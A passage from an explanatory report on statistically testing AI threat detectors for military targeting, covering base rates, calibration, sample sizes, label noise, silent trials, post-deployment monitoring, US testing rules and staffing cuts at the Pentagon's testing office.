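From the hit rate and the false-positive rate, the developer can calculate what share of alarms would be real at any base rate.

| Base rate | Real alarms, general model | Real alarms, fine-tuned model |
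|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 82% |
| 10% | 77% | 33% |
| 1% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.4% |

The calculation takes minutes and can show that a model would flag more items than its reviewers can handle. It is valid only if the items in use resemble those in the test. If the base rate is uncertain, the developer should publish results for the whole range of plausible rates, not just the most favorable one.

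### Check confidence in each group

Errors in a model's confidence can cancel out across groups. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 alarms in open desert and 100 in a town. If 95 of the desert alarms and 65 of the town alarms are real, then 80% of all the alarms are real and the model looks perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer in the town who relies on its confidence would trust it too much.

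The developer should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of terrain, sensor and object, after correcting the probabilities for the base rate. Each group needs many items. With 100 alarms at 80% confidence, the measured share of real threats can easily be 8 percentage points off by chance. With only 20 alarms in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model would show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 7 points. Small groups can therefore make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, or hide real miscalibration.

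### Test reviewers with each model and without one

The people who check the alarms should judge some items alone, some with the general model and some with the fine-tuned one, in random order and without seeing any item twice. The researchers then compare the final decisions. A better model may not lead to better decisions, because people are often bad at combining an aid's evidence with their own.

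The test should also measure workload. At a 1% base rate, the general model raises 258 alarms for every 10,000 items and the fine-tuned model raises 2,070. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the general model's alarms take about 4 hours and the fine-tuned model's about 35. A reviewer who has only 4 hours must either hurry or leave most of the fine-tuned model's alarms unchecked.

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, so the base rate in this test should be realistic. To include 100 threats at a base rate of 1%, the researchers need 10,000 decisions in each of the three conditions, for example from 40 people who each make 250. A smaller test with a higher share of threats is still useful for comparing the models, but it will probably underestimate how often reviewers miss threats in real use. No short test can show how reviewers will behave after months of false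 alarms, or when they believe a missile is coming towards them.

### How many items are enough

Finding no false positives does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a check catches none of n known defects, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its true catch rate at about 3/n. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applied this rule to an automated check that caught none of 23 known defects. The result was consistent with a true catch rate as high as 13%.

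To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 harmless items and get no false positives. If there are even a few false positives, the test needs considerably more items.

| False positives found | Harmless items needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A model with an acceptable false positive rate can still fail this test by chance. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 3,000 items. The developer should therefore plan a larger test and set its size in advance, since adding items until the result looks good would invalidate the bound on the false positive rate. The items also need to be independent, so 3,000 frames of one parked truck would not count as 3,000 items.

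In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show that a new system has a lower rate, testers would need to run it on 60,000 harmless flights without an error, including enough flights by jets with broken transponders.

Estimating a hit rate takes a large sample too. A model that catches 9 of 10 threats could have a true hit rate from about 60% to 98%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

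An analyst can use a bootstrap interval to judge whether two models really differ. Suppose the test has 500 threats and 500 harmless items. The analyst draws 500 threats at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst draws 500 harmless items the same way, calculates both models' d′ on the new set, and records the difference. The analyst repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval.

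Each draw must keep both models' scores for an item together, because the models tend to do poorly on the same items. If the items come from a few long videos, the analyst should draw whole videos.

In the invented example, if the two models' errors were unrelated, the interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.5 to +0.2, so the test could not establish that discrimination had fallen. Establishing a fall of that size would take roughly 1,700 items of each kind, or fewer if the models' errors overlapped. The rise in false positives, from 10 to 100 among the 500 harmless items, would still be obvious. A bootstrap fails when a model has no false positives, because every resampled set will also have none. The analyst should then use the rule of three.

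### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect detector will get a poor score if the labels in the test are wrong. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 medical cases labelled by an error-prone language model. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels were correct for 90% of healthy patients (90% specificity), a perfect detector appeared to find only 53% of cases.

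The labels correctly mark all 1,000 sick patients, but also mark 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones as sick. The perfect detector flags the 1,000 and clears the 900, so it seems to have found 1,000 of 1,900 cases. In general, if the labels miss no threats, a perfect detector's apparent hit rate is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

where p is the base rate and s is the specificity of the labels. The damage grows quickly as threats become rarer.

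| Specificity of the labels | Apparent hit rate, 10% threats | Apparent hit rate, 1% threats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |

(The paper's abstract pairs the 53% with a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives the correct 90%.)

Balancing a test set with equal numbers of items labelled as threats and as harmless doesn't remove label errors. If 10% of the original items are threats and the labellers have 90% specificity, 47% of the items labelled as threats would be harmless, even if the labellers caught every real threat. Label errors also favour a fine-tuned model over the general one if the same people labelled the training and test items, because the fine-tuned model may have learned their mistakes.

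Asking a language model for the same label many times adds little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each, under three sets of instructions. On the balanced part of the benchmark, ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This follows from the correlation ρ between ratings of the same item:

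effective number of ratings = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten ratings with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ratings. A standard statistical method that assumed the ratings were independent given the right answer underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings. A method that allowed for the correlation did much better. But when a model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, adding some human labels improved only the estimate of how common right answers were, not the classification of individual answers.

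The labels in a threat test should come from better evidence than the detector gets, such as a site visit, a second sensor or a working attack on the software. If that is too expensive for every item, specialists can check random samples of the items labelled as threats and those labelled harmless to estimate how many labels are wrong. Checking only the items where the new model disagreed with the label would bias the result in the model's favour.

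### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a detector runs on live data but operators don't see its verdicts, so its mistakes can't lead anyone to fire. The developer records the verdicts and later compares them with what the objects turned out to be. Running the general and fine-tuned models side by side extends the earlier comparison to real weather, faulty equipment and harmless objects that nobody thought to test.

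A silent trial usually measures false positives much better than hits. A month of live data from a war like the 2003 Iraq war would contain tens of thousands of harmless flights but only about nine missiles, too few to estimate the hit rate usefully. The developer would need more threats from exercises or planted examples, which may be easier to recognize than real ones.

Investigators also tend to follow up only the alarms. In the invented example, they would find that 60 of the general model's 258 alarms were real, but they would not find the 40 threats it missed among the 9,742 unflagged items. A random check of 500 unflagged items would find about two of these threats. Investigators can search more efficiently by checking a larger share of the items just under the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If they check half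 of the items near the threshold and one in 100 of the rest, each miss they find counts as two in the first group and 100 in the second.

### Monitoring when the truth is seldom known

Once a detector is in use, the number of alarms is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. If H is the hit rate, F the false-positive rate and p the base rate, the share of items that raise an alarm is

q = pH + (1 − p)F, so p = (q − F) / (H − F)

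Suppose the general model's alarms rise from 258 to 456 per 10,000 items. Its false-positive rate may have doubled to 4%, or the share of threats may have risen from 1% to 4.4%, and the alarm count alone isn't enough to tell which. The count is even less useful for noticing misses. If the hit rate fell by half, from 60% to 30%, alarms would drop by only 30, to 228, which is within the normal variation of about 32 either way.

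The formula fails when a detector flags nothing and its hit and false-positive rates are both close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found this with an automated check on an AI agent that took food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Monitoring helps only if a warning reaches someone who can stop the system. In a larger set of 220 conversations, a language model had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that could block a release was not connected to those notes. The analyst who noticed the change at the Minab school had likewise recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

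Operators can get more reliable evidence by regularly testing the detector on planted cases with known answers and investigating a random sample of live cases, including unflagged ones. They should repeat the original tests whenever developers change the model, the sensors or the instructions, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse. Planted cases would have a good chance of revealing a broken IFF interrogator like the one on USS Gettysburg, but they won't reveal a new enemy tactic until someone learns of it and adds an example.

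### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, covers much of this plan. It requires an independent set of test data that developers don't see, that shares no items with the training data, and that includes unfamiliar examples. Testers must also evaluate how people and the system work together.

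The manual calls for new tests when a model changes. Test plans must state when and how often developers train a model, and which regression tests (checks that a change hasn't damaged something that used to work) accompany the training. Each programme must also define what will trigger further testing after the system enters service. But the manual doesn't set a maximum false-positive rate, and its standard examples of metrics are accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the hit rate). On a balanced test of the invented models, accuracy and recall rise while precision falls from 97% to 82%, which might not worry anyone. The manual also calls for operationally representative data, and a tester who matched the base rate to operational conditions would find a precision of 4%.

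More importantly, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because test procedures for them were not yet mature. It would cover an ordinary image classifier fine-tuned on labelled vehicles, but not a language model such as the one in the Maven Smart System.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the armed services to test any changes made after a weapon's initial operational test. That wording is broad enough to include fine-tuning. Some autonomous weapons also need new approval from senior officials if a change to their algorithms or targets takes them outside the earlier approval.

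The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, describes a House defence bill that would extend Pentagon AI policy to systems that influence target development.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 version may already be out of date. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

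### The Pentagon's testing office since 2025

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the manual, oversees realistic tests of major weapons independently of the programmes that build them. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

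GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists 89 authorized civilian posts at the testing office before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, about half the original number. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented problems. This warning is the staff's judgement, not a count of defects that testers missed. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

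Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (2026) objected to the cuts in an August letter to Hegseth. Also citing the audit, they put the original number of civilian posts at 126. They noted that only 15 of about 110 rapid-acquisition efforts were on the office's oversight list in February. By 31 July, the office had also removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. Without them, outsiders are less likely to learn about a false-positive problem before an accident.

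A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The written rules call for a fair amount of testing, but there are probably too few people to check that programmes do it.

### The case for faster fielding

Testing takes time, and people may die while a better detector waits for approval. The White House memorandum argues that AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise, and that bureaucracy slowed its adoption while competitors moved ahead. Similarly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth justified the cuts to the testing office by writing that redundant work there was hindering the rapid deployment of the best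 systems. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

Drones are the strongest example, since an enemy can change them quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". If a base has no working defence against drones, even a mediocre detector may be much better than nothing.

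Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and how likely the new model is to be worse. Let q be the chance that it is worse, G the deaths it would prevent each month if it is better, and L the extra deaths it would cause each month if it is worse. If the model would be in use for T months and the test takes t months, testing saves lives when

q × L × T > (1 − q) × G × t

Suppose the chance of a worse model is 10%, G and L are both two deaths a month, and the model would be in use for a year. Testing would prevent an expected 2.4 deaths from a worse model. A one-month delay would lead to an expected 1.8 deaths, so the test is worthwhile, but a two-month delay would lead to 3.6, so it is not. This assumes that the test is always right and that without it nobody would notice all year that the model was worse. The same rule may not suit every weapon. A false alarm that makes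 someone look through binoculars does far less harm than one that launches a missile near an airport, so L is much larger for the missile.

Critics of faster fielding worry that the Pentagon will save time by cutting tests. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revised Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it.

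Much of the delay is avoidable. Once a labelled test set exists, the developer can run both models, draw the curves and recalculate for several base rates in a day or so. Collecting the labels and testing reviewers take longer, but both can start while the model is in training. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, partly to deliver weapons sooner. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to Warren and Norcross it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

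In an emergency, a commander could still use a partly tested detector under tight limits, for instance only to alert people or only in areas closed to civilian aircraft, while a silent trial tested its wider use. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* also proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend a targeting system in comparable missions until independent reviewers have examined it. That would limit how long a bad model stayed in use, but only after it had contributed to a disaster and someone had established that it was involved.
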